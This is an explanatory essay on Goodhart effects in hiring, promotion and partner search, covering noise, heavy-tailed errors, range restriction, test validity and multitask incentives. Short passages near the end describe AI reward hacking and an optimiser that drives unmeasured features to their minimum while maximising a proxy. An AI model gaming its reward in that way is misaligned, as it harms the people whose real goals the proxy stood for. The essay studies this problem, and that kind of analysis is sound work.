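# Goodhart effects when optimising proxies for social outcomes such as matching and hiring

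## Goals, measures and two ways of optimising

A Goodhart effect occurs when people optimise a measurable proxy for something they want, and doing so weakens the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The idea began in monetary policy and has since spread to education, management and artificial intelligence. It is relevant to hiring and to the search for a partner because people have to choose years before the result they want can occur.

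An employer choosing among forty applicants for a bookkeeping job wants someone who will keep accurate accounts, get on with the office and still be there in three years. When she chooses, she has only their CVs, the results of a one-hour test and her notes from six interviews. Similarly, a man who joins a dating app to find a lasting relationship has to choose whom to write to using photographs, a few lines of text and a list of the users who have liked him back. The firm behind the app can count matches (two users who have each liked the other), but it will seldom learn which couples are still together five years later.

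The well-kept accounts and the lasting relationship are *goals*, the results that people want. The test score and the match are *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of a goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for or rewards high values of the proxy. An employer who uses the test only to drop the five weakest of forty applicants applies little pressure, while one who hires the top scorer out of four thousand applies a great deal. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising the proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a similar definition. The term does not cover a link that was already weak before anyone optimised the proxy.

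Proxies are useful because, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, they let people make decisions when what they value is too complicated to measure. But a correlation between a proxy and a goal in past records may not hold once the proxy is optimised. Suppose that among a firm's present staff, those with higher test scores do better work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why this does not show that the hiring policy with the highest scores will also bring in the best workers. The correlation describes outcomes under the old way of hiring, and the new policy will produce new outcomes. The paper also notes that some proxies remain reliable when optimised, and that the Goodhart effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

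### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and began to target the quantity of money, which looked easier to manage. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, describes what happened in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018). Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) whose relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation, had so far been the most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust could explain part of that, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

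At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, and has said that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later gave two reasons for such breakdowns. People subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities, who want to report success, may also change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation they notice. The second reason also applies to a personnel department that sets itself a target for filling posts quickly and then reports on its own progress.

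The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view through evaluating social programmes, arguably before Goodhart. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, so the staff held quick and ineffective interviews. When managers rated them by placements, the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place, and those who most needed help lost out.

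The best-known wording is more general than either of these: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the reformulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities. The sentence is handy, but it gives no exceptions and no mechanism. An employer cannot tell from it whether to worry about luck in the test, applicants who cheat, or the test itself.

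### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four variants. The hiring and dating cases below are illustrations of each.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a bookkeeper's test score is true skill plus luck on the day. The top scorer probably had both, so the employer should expect somebody a little less skilled than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the one variant that nobody can avoid, since every inexact measure contains some error to select for. It is also fairly mild. In their simple model, applicants above the cut-off are still better on average than applicants in general, but the employer expects too much of them.

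In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a region where the relationship previously observed between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary users of a dating app, a quick reply may well be a sign of interest. But if the app ranks people by speed of reply, the top accounts could be ones that answer within a second at four in the morning, which suggests that their replies are automated. In that case, a different process generates the extreme values. Selection can also go wrong when the relationship is the same everywhere but the chooser has learned it too crudely, for instance by fitting a straight line to a curve. An employer whose staff all had between one and five years' experience has no data on what the twentieth year adds.

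*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose that posts a firm fills quickly tend to get good hires, because a clear job description attracts suitable people and also makes it easier to choose among them. The firm then orders its managers to fill every post within three weeks, and they comply by dropping the second interview. Time to fill falls, but the descriptions are as vague as before, and speed no longer goes with good hires. If the firm had improved the descriptions instead, both speed and quality would have improved. Speed would still have become a weaker indicator of quality, because the descriptions would now be about equally clear for every post, and differences in their clarity had created the link.

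The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own aims. For example, applicants discover that screening software counts certain words and add those words to their CVs. This is *gaming*, which means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to reflect. Manheim and Garrabrant separately treat cases in which the person in charge creates the motive by offering a reward. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story about a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed the snakes. A firm that pays recruiters for each filled post runs a similar risk, since a recruiter earns as much from a hire who leaves within the year as from one who stays.

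The four often occur together. They are worth separating mainly because their remedies differ. For example, a longer test averages out luck but does nothing about an applicant who has bought the answers.

### No further gain, or actual harm

Goodhart's law can refer to either of two claims. The ordinary claim is that optimising a proxy stops helping beyond some point, so that selecting for higher scores no longer brings better employees. The strong claim is that further optimisation makes the outcome worse, until people are worse off than if they had never optimised at all. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) similarly distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the distribution of the proxy's errors.

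Majka and El-Mhamdi refine this into four outcomes under ever stricter selection. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among those selected, but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The benign case is easy to overlook because an employer who finds that test scores no longer separate the good finalists from the very good ones may conclude that the test has failed, even though selecting on the test is what produced a good group of finalists.

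"Worse" also needs a baseline, as a small example from Neth shows. Suppose that the value of a world is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and that resources are limited. The best feasible world has about 3.3 of each, or 6.6 in total. A planner who can measure only happiness will maximise it and end with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The same result is a slight improvement if the world began with 2 of each, for a total of 4, but a serious loss if it began with 3 of each, for a total of 6.

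Neth therefore defines two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the shortfall against the best achievable result, and actual proxy loss is the shortfall against the status quo. A hiring test could easily cause ideal proxy loss without actual proxy loss. It may pick worse people than an all-knowing panel would, but better people than a manager who relied on first impressions. To support the strong version for hiring or dating, one needs to know how people chose before the score was introduced, as well as the score's defects.

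### Why good matches are hard to measure

The most obvious difficulty is delay. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) observes that organisations find short-term quantities, such as click rates and monthly customer losses, much easier to measure than long-term trends. A dating firm can know the same day whether a new ranking produced more matches. If it waited ten years to count marriages, it would have replaced the ranking long before it had the results.

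Our employer will also find out only how the bookkeeper she hires turns out, and will learn nothing about the other thirty-nine. If her test wrongly rejects a certain kind of person, she can't discover the mistake from her own records, because they include nobody of that kind. Similarly, the man on the dating app doesn't find out how things would have gone with the people he passed over.

Economists call any pairing of two sides of a market a "match", and much of a match's quality depends on how well the two sides suit each other. A bookkeeper who thrives in a quiet family firm may be miserable in a large open office, so a single score for that bookkeeper cannot be right for both employers. Both sides also choose, so an employer who makes offers only to the candidates everyone else wants may fail to fill the job.

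People also react to being measured. Employers and daters infer hidden qualities from *signals*, which are observable actions or credentials such as a degree, a reference or a carefully written first message. Once people know which signals count, they produce more of them. *Inputs, outputs, and valued outcomes* gives an example from academic hiring, where committees that look at publication counts encourage researchers to split a single study into several papers. Committees use these counts because they want good research but can't observe its quality directly.

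Finally, the recommendations usually come from a company with its own commercial interests. Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, compares recommending jobs with recommending romantic partners. In both, the user leaves for good after an ideal recommendation. By Griffith's account, everyone's incentives were roughly aligned for jobs. In dating, users pay for the service, so the firm loses a paying customer when it makes a perfect recommendation.

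### Two problems that look like Goodhart effects

Bad results from a score do not by themselves establish a Goodhart effect, because the measure may have been poor from the start. If an employer chose bookkeepers by height, the hires would be no better than a random draw, even before any applicant had heard of the rule, because height is not linked to bookkeeping skill. A Goodhart effect is a decline in the link between proxy and goal caused by optimisation pressure. Detecting one requires comparing that link before and after the pressure, or under light and heavy pressure. A firm whose measure was always poor should look for a better one, but a firm whose good measure went bad under pressure may see the same thing happen to its replacement.

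A conflict of interest is a different problem again. Suppose a dating firm wants revenue, tracks subscription renewals, and ranks profiles to keep people subscribing. Renewals may be an excellent measure of what the firm wants, and may remain so however hard the firm tries to increase them. Users are still badly served, because the firm was never pursuing their goal. A better proxy for the firm's goal would only make things worse for them. They need a firm with different incentives, or some power over this one.

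Real cases mix these problems. A firm might adopt matches in good faith as a proxy for relationships, see the link weaken as it redesigns the app to produce more matches, and then keep the measure because matches turn out to increase subscription sales.

### Direct and indirect optimisation

*Direct optimisation* means choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy for the goal. According to *When can optimization be done safely*, any such procedure needs a set of candidates, a metric and a process that searches the set. Mathematicians write the simplest version as arg max, the input that gives a function its largest value. An employer who scores every applicant and hires the top one is using arg max. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that most optimisation is some variant of arg max.

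An employer can also delegate the search. Demski and Garrabrant describe a common habit of "passing the buck", which means finding something that will itself search for a solution. A firm does this when it gives recruiters a target and lets them choose the method. This is still direct optimisation of the target, although the recruiters now do the searching.

*Indirect optimisation* means pursuing the goal by setting rules, limiting how hard a proxy is optimised, or exploring, instead of maximising the proxy. Economists who design markets mostly set rules. For instance, they look for *strategy-proof* procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The aim is to get honest information without having to score honesty.

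Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the *reward*, offers ways to limit optimisation pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the reward as a proxy, built from human ratings, the judgements of other AI systems or automatic checks, for an objective that developers cannot observe. Designers may therefore restrict how far the system goes in raising it. Neth discusses a version that needs no mathematics, in which people pursue the proxy while watching whether things are getting better or worse overall, stop when they get worse, and then look for a better proxy. An employer could explore by hiring a few people from the middle of the ranking to find out whether the ranking is right.

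Someone looking for a partner can optimise indirectly without any of this machinery. According to *nostalgebraist recursive Goodhart's law*, it is fine to write down a function that roughly represents one's preferences, but risky to keep using it after those preferences change. For example, if a man meets someone he likes who fails two items on his checklist, he can revise the checklist.

Indirect methods can use scores. An employer who shortlists the twenty applicants with the best test results and then chooses among them by lot is using an indirect method, as defined here, because the employer uses the proxy without maximising it. The distinction depends on how heavily a method relies on the score and what else it uses.

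The case for indirect optimisation in hiring and partner search can be set out as an argument:

1. Nobody can measure the goal in time to choose by it.
2. Every available proxy omits something that matters to the goal, or people can fake it.
3. Optimisation pressure widens the gap between proxy and goal.
4. Indirect methods put less pressure on the proxy, or draw out better information than the proxy contains.
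5. Therefore, in hiring and partner search, indirect methods will serve the goal better than direct optimisation of a proxy.

The conclusion depends on each premise. If employers could observe three years of bookkeeping in advance, they could simply maximise that. If the proxy were complete and nobody could fake it, maximising it would be as good as maximising the goal. If selection pressure did not affect the gap between proxy and goal, an employer could select as hard as she liked without doing further harm. And an indirect method that relied just as heavily on the old score, with no new information, would have all the same faults. The conclusion also compares two methods, so it could be false even if the third premise were true. A score that loses half its value under pressure may still be more useful than a cautious procedure that was of little use to begin with.

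## Choosing the highest scorer

Regressional Goodhart, the variant that comes from noise, occurs even when nobody cheats. Suppose 100 people apply for the bookkeeping job. Let G be an applicant's quality and e the error in measuring it, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. The two are independent, and each follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The score is M = G + e. The highest of 100 such scores averages about 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average, so the top scorer's expected quality is only about 1.77. If that person took a second test of the same kind, their score would average about 1.77, because their quality would be the same but the error would be new. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

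An employer who read the score as the applicant's actual quality would therefore expect twice what she gets, but she would still be right to use the test. Choosing at random would give her an average quality of 0, and choosing with perfect knowledge would give her 2.51, so the test gets her about 70% of the possible improvement. With 1,000 applicants, the top score would average 4.58 and the top scorer's quality 2.29, so she would hire a better bookkeeper but overestimate their quality by more.

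Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, describe the same effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and pick the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's true value tends to fall below its estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. In a correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart, because a clearly better option will usually have the highest estimate even without a lucky error.

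Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. In the bookkeeping model this means halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking, so the employer hires the same person but with more realistic expectations. The correction affects the choice only when she has measured some applicants more accurately than others. Suppose one applicant scores 3.0 on a single test, and another averages 2.4 over four tests. Averaging four tests cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so she should multiply the second score by 0.8 rather than 0.5. The first applicant's expected quality is then 1.5 and the second's is 1.92, so she should hire the second.

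In this model, selection weakens the link between proxy and goal. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all applicants, about 0.38 among the top tenth and about 0.30 among the top hundredth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors it keeps falling towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If α is the fraction selected and ε is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of quality, the correlation among those selected is approximately 1 / (ε√(2 ln(1/α))) when α is very small. Going from the top hundredth to the top ten-thousandth divides that expression by only about 1.4.

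Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the result to errors that depend on quality, as when a test gives inflated scores to strong or weak candidates. If quality has variance a, the error has a smaller variance b, and the two have covariance c, then the expected quality of candidates who score above a high bar m is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The multiplier is always positive under these conditions, so expected quality keeps rising with the bar even though the correlation falls to zero. This is the benign case from the previous section.

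### When a few errors are enormous

The benign result depends on large errors being very rare. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations in an applicant's favour occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, errors that large are still uncommon but much more frequent, and the highest scores may then be mostly error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang first take a borderline case. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are exponential, so an error known to exceed some level exceeds it by the same average amount whatever the level. Once the minimum score is above 1, raising it further doesn't change the distribution of quality among those who reach it. Within that group, the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero. Their expected quality stays at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.58 if the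 average error is 1, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random choice.

If errors follow a power law, with the density of errors of size x proportional to 1/x^β, expected quality first rises with the bar and then falls back towards the average of the whole pool. For example, when β = 3.5, the best possible applicant (quality 1) needs an error of at least 1 to clear a bar of 2, while the worst (quality 0) needs an error of at least 2, so the best is about 5.7 times as likely to succeed. At a bar of 10 they need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the ratio drops to 1.3. At a bar of 100 the ratio is about 1.03, so clearing the bar depends almost entirely on luck.

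The correlation between score and quality can also turn negative among people who clear a high bar. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that people of quality g who clear a high bar m have an average score of m + (m − g)/(β − 2), which is higher for people of lower quality. At a bar of 2, the worst applicants who clear it average 3.33 and the best average 2.67. An employer who ranks her shortlist by score therefore favours the weaker people on it.

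This is worse than stopping earlier, but no worse than drawing lots. As long as the errors have nothing to do with quality, a better applicant needs less luck to clear a given bar, so the people who clear it can't be worse on average than the pool. When quality and error both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. If extreme talent is more common than extreme error, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers approaches 1, and picking the highest score is an excellent policy.

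They also offer a rule of thumb, which is too strict as general advice. Under this rule, a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.99 would justify selecting no more narrowly than the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. Yet in the bookkeeping model, taking the best of 100 worked well with a correlation of only 0.71. In their own example, where errors have a power-law tail and quality has a thinner one, harm appears only when selecting around the top one in four million. A high correlation gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors, but one needs some reason to suspect them.

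In hiring, a heavy tail could come from rare fabricated records that beat every honest one. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 submits a record that scores 10 regardless of the applicant's real quality, and that these applicants are of average quality. Everyone else follows the original model. This has the same effect as a power law.

| Applicants | Average top score, all honest | Average quality of top scorer, all honest | Average quality of top scorer, 1 in 1,000 records fabricated |
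|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 5.20 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

A pool of 100 applicants usually contains no fabricated records, so they hardly matter, but a pool of 5,000 almost always contains one, which gets the highest score. The test and its correlation with quality among ordinary applicants are the same in every row. A clerk who typed 95 instead of 9.5 would produce the same result without any dishonesty. A later section deals with applicants who adapt to the score.

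Past experience may give no warning, since the chance of seeing no fabricated records in 200 earlier applications is about 82%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that AI developers who cannot describe the gap between proxy and intent mathematically cannot locate in advance the point at which the proxy breaks down, and concludes that optimisation needs a principled limit. An employer cannot locate that point either, but she can telephone the top scorer's last employer before making an offer, and a call costs far less than improving the test for all 5,000 applicants.

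Choosing the highest scorer is worse than drawing lots only if the errors favour bad applicants. If the people with fabricated records had an average quality of −1, the employer with 5,000 applicants would hire someone with an expected quality of about −0.98. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a continuous version, in which quality cannot go below zero and the largest errors go mostly to people of low quality. The expected quality of those who clear a high bar m is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b is the exponent of the error's tail. For b = 3, doubling an already high bar cuts expected quality to about a quarter. Oddly, a lighter tail (a larger b) makes quality fall faster, because in this construction it ties large errors more closely to low quality. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, quality has no lower limit and the expected quality of those selected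 falls without limit as the bar rises, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

These examples show that such cases are possible, but how often they occur is an empirical question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own simulation is a little closer to practice. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen, and the designers' measure of his satisfaction underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, measured and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, gave a real satisfaction of 986, while the best setting would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this result suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a toy model with one invented user.

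### Judging a test by the people who passed it

Selection can also make a good test look bad, an effect psychologists call *range restriction*. If our employer hires the top tenth of a large pool and compares her staff's test scores with their work three years later, the model above gives a correlation of about 0.38, compared with 0.71 among the applicants. Her staff all scored highly, so the differences between their scores are small and owe more to luck. Her records also leave out the people whose low scores correctly predicted poor work.

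The correlation between test results and job performance can even reverse if the employer hires on two criteria. Suppose 100 applicants divide equally into four groups, according to whether they do well on the test and whether they are reliable. Doing well on the test adds 1 point to job performance, and being reliable adds 3. The employer hires everyone who does well on the test, is reliable, or both.

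| Group of 25 applicants | Job performance | Hired? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong test, reliable | 4 | Yes |
| Strong test, unreliable | 1 | Yes |
| Weak test, reliable | 3 | Yes |
| Weak test, unreliable | 0 | No |

Among all applicants, those with strong tests perform better, averaging 2.5 against 1.5. Among the people she hired, they still average 2.5, but those with weak tests average 3. This is because the only people hired with weak tests were reliable, and reliability matters more than the test, so the test seems to predict worse work. Statisticians call this selection on a common effect, because both qualities affect who gets hired and the comparison includes only those who were. If she had 75 posts to fill and dropped the test, she would have to choose the last 25 people at random from the unreliable applicants, and they would average 0.5 instead of 1.

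A weak or negative correlation between test scores and job performance among current staff is poor evidence that optimisation has spoiled the test, because a test that works as well as it ever did could produce the same correlation.

### How well common methods predict performance

Range restriction is central to a long dispute about how well employers can predict job performance. The usual measure is *validity*, the correlation between scores on a selection method and later performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of earlier research became the standard reference, and its validities were corrected for range restriction and for unreliable measures of performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that those corrections were often much too large.

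Their reasoning follows from how researchers collect the data. If a firm hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among the people hired is only 0.60 of what it was among applicants, and correcting for this raises the correlation by 67%. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and whom the firm had chosen another way, such as by interview. Choosing by interview barely narrows the spread of test scores unless the interview and the test agree closely. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 and the firm hires more than a tenth of applicants, the spread is still at least 0.90 of what it was among applicants. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction from the first kind of study to both kinds.

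The table gives some of the old and new estimates. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions. "Biodata" here means questions about a person's background, with each answer scored by how well it has predicted performance in the past. The last column gives the level that validity should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low end across settings |
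|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

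In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress the spread of validity estimates as much as their averages. They suggest reading the validity of structured interviews as 0.42 "plus or minus .24". A cautious employer might prefer biodata, which has a slightly lower average but less risk of a poor result. They also report a newer analysis, using only studies from this century, that puts the validity of cognitive ability at 0.23. The final version of that analysis, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, gives 0.22.

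Defenders of ability tests reject the revision, arguing that most of the evidence on ability comes from US Employment Service studies that recorded the spread of scores in each sample, and that these records show substantial range restriction even among people already in the job. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists, but that studies often don't report how the employer originally chose its staff. Fine (2025) compared the two kinds of study by giving the same assessment to samples of existing and applicant consumers at two large financial institutions, with no range restriction among the applicants. The validities did not differ significantly. This favours small corrections, but it is only indirect evidence about employees.

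The practical advice is just as divided. According to the University of Surrey (2024), Stephen Woods and Fiona Patterson recommend in a review that graduate recruiters give ability tests less weight straight away and perhaps replace them later. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the continued use of these tests in both hiring and admissions.

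If scores and performance follow normal distributions, an employer who hires the top scorer out of 100 gains 2.51 times the validity, in standard deviations of performance. For an ability test, the gain is 1.28 on the 1998 figure and 0.55 on the newest one, and for a structured interview it is about 1.05. All are well below the 1.77 of the bookkeeping model, which assumed a better test than any in the table, but all are clearly better than picking at random. Combining methods also helps. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods together have a validity of 0.61, which falls only to 0.56 without the ability test. On the older figures, leaving out that test would have lowered the validity by 0.20.

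### Promoting the best salespeople

A firm that promotes its best salesperson to sales manager is also choosing the highest scorer. The score is unusually good, because sales records are objective and cover years of real work. But a manager spends much of the day coaching staff, setting quotas and assigning territories, and a good salesperson may do these things badly. *The Peter Principle*, a satirical book from 1969, claimed that employees tend to rise until they reach a job they can't do.

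In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested a version of this claim with records from a company that makes sales-tracking software. The data covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of these workers to manager. The researchers measured a manager's quality by how the same subordinates' sales changed when they moved to or from that manager, so a manager who inherited a strong team got no credit for its strength.

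Better sellers were more likely to be promoted, but among those promoted, better sellers tended to become worse managers. On its own, this proves little, because a weak seller who gets promoted probably has some other quality that impressed the firm. The negative correlation could therefore arise even if the firms chose perfectly.

Benson and colleagues therefore compared workers who had narrowly won promotion. In months when a firm promotes many people, it reaches further down its list and promotes some workers it would otherwise have passed over. The researchers identified these borderline cases using the firm's promotion rate that month, excluding the worker and the worker's own team. If firms were promoting purely for management ability, borderline candidates should make equally good managers whatever their sales. But the high sellers did worse, which suggests that firms had accepted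 lower management potential in return for high sales. The researchers estimated that average manager quality would be 30% higher if firms promoted whoever seemed likely to manage best. The number of colleagues a worker had shared sales with predicted good management but had no consistent link with promotion.

Regression to the mean could explain part of such a pattern, since a record year of sales is partly luck, but the researchers tested for this and found that it did not account for their results. The main problem seems to be that sales are a good proxy for performance as a salesperson but a poor one for performance as a manager. If the firm's only aim were to find good managers, promoting the top seller would be a mistake even with no measurement error.

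Promoting the best salespeople may not be a mistake. Benson and colleagues point out that the prospect of promotion also gives everyone else a reason to sell, so firms may knowingly accept worse managers in exchange for more sales effort. Firms put less weight on sales when the new manager would lead a large team, where a bad choice does more harm, and when they already rewarded selling with strong performance pay. We would expect both patterns if firms were balancing management quality against sales effort. But the 30% is an estimate of the loss in management quality, while the value of the extra effort is only inferred from how firms behave. About 4% of the workers were promoted during the study, and the incentive argument depends on how much harder the other 96% worked in the hope of promotion.

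## Qualities the measure leaves out

A firm that promotes people on their sales learns nothing about how well they coach, so it picks some poor managers. Omissions do a different kind of damage when people's pay or standing depends on the measure, because they shift their effort towards what it counts. A recruiter with a bonus for filling posts quickly can fill them sooner by checking fewer references. The firm then gets worse hires, even though she hasn't cheated and the record of her speed is accurate.

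The management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward something other than the behaviour they want in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hope that professors will teach well, but reward them mainly for publications. Orphanages exist to find children good homes, but the director's budget, staff and prestige grow with the number of children in residence, which gives the director a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr thought one cause was a fascination with objective criteria, which leads managers to reward what they can count, and this often omits the behaviour they hope for.

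Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that a reward system may look inconsistent because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A firm with vacancies wants both speed and good hires. It needs to know how much it can reward speed before the loss in quality outweighs the gain, which Kerr's examples can't establish.

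### An agent with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer (the *principal*) and a worker (the *agent*) who divides her effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from effort on every task but sees only imperfect measures of some, each equal to the effort plus a random error. The worker receives a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. She dislikes uncertain pay, and her cost of effort rises ever more steeply as she works harder. However, she is content to work up to some number of hours for the salary alone, so the employer needs a bonus only to get more than that.

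Suppose a recruiter has two tasks. One is speed, which the firm measures by *time to fill*, the number of days from opening a post to filling it. The other is fit, which includes calling referees and finding out what the team needs, and which the firm cannot measure in time to pay for it. If the best arrangement has her working on both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on speed is, in slightly simplified notation:

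α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²D)

Here α is the bonus per unit of measured speed, B₁ is the firm's gain from a little more effort on speed, and B₂ is its gain from a little more effort on fit. The number k is how much effort on fit the recruiter gives up for each extra unit of effort on speed. In the denominator, r is her dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error in measuring speed, and D is larger when she responds less to a bonus.

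The denominator reflects an older idea in economics, that a bonus on a noisy measure should be smaller because it makes pay depend on luck. The second task affects the numerator. Suppose an extra hour on speed is worth $30 to the firm and an hour on fit is worth $50. If each extra hour on speed displaces 24 minutes of work on fit, then k is 0.4 and the numerator is 30 − 0.4 × 50, or $10, so the firm should pay at most a third of what speed is worth to it. If each extra hour displaces 36 minutes, the best bonus is zero, even if the firm measures speed perfectly and the recruiter doesn't mind risk. Above 36 minutes, the best bonus is negative, so the firm would ideally reduce the recruiter's pay for working faster.

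The key condition is therefore that effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. When effort on one makes effort on the other easier, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for speed alone. That could happen if a recruiter who reads applications promptly also remembers the candidates better.

Tasks compete most strongly for a worker's time when the burden of her work depends only on her total hours. She then puts every hour into whichever task pays most. On a fixed salary no task pays more than another, so she will follow a request to spend 15 hours of a 40-hour week filling posts and 25 assessing candidates. If she gets a bonus for speed, however small, she will spend all 40 hours filling posts, and perhaps a few more. If hires whom nobody has assessed are worthless to the firm, it pays the bonus and gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this result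 for a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure timely completion but not courtesy or attention to detail, so the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

Real recruiters are less extreme, since many take pride in a good hire and most dislike complaints from managers. The general formula accounts for this with a smaller k. But the extreme case shows why weak incentives can be best. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less, and she can only do the second when she can't measure the task.

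Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many employees receive a plain salary even where objective measures of their output exist. They point out that clauses on timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but surprisingly rare in home remodelling. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, so has reason to protect it. These patterns fit the model but are weak tests of it, because each has other possible explanations. For instance, homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a completion clause anyway.

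Under the model, a firm also has alternatives to dropping the time-to-fill target. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. One recruiter could find candidates and earn a bonus for speed, while a colleague on a fixed salary decides who is suitable. A firm could also forbid offers until somebody has spoken to two referees, since restrictions can partly substitute for incentives. How much these measures would help depends on k, which varies from firm to firm. An employer could estimate k by introducing the target in some departments before others and comparing how the new staff turn out.

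### Why omitted features fall

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes the recruiter's own preferences, but computer scientists have studied the same problem with an optimiser that has no aims beyond the measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying a reward for an AI system as closely related to the economists' problem of designing incentives for an agent whose actions the principal can't fully observe.

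*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as a list of features that people care about. More of any feature is better, and each has a lower bound. A constraint function, which also rises with every feature, determines which states are feasible. The proxy counts only some of the features, and the optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

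Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Suppose the process has settled on a state where fit, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. Reducing fit slightly frees resources that the optimiser can use to increase speed. The new state stays within the resource limit and has a higher proxy value, so the old state did not maximise the proxy.

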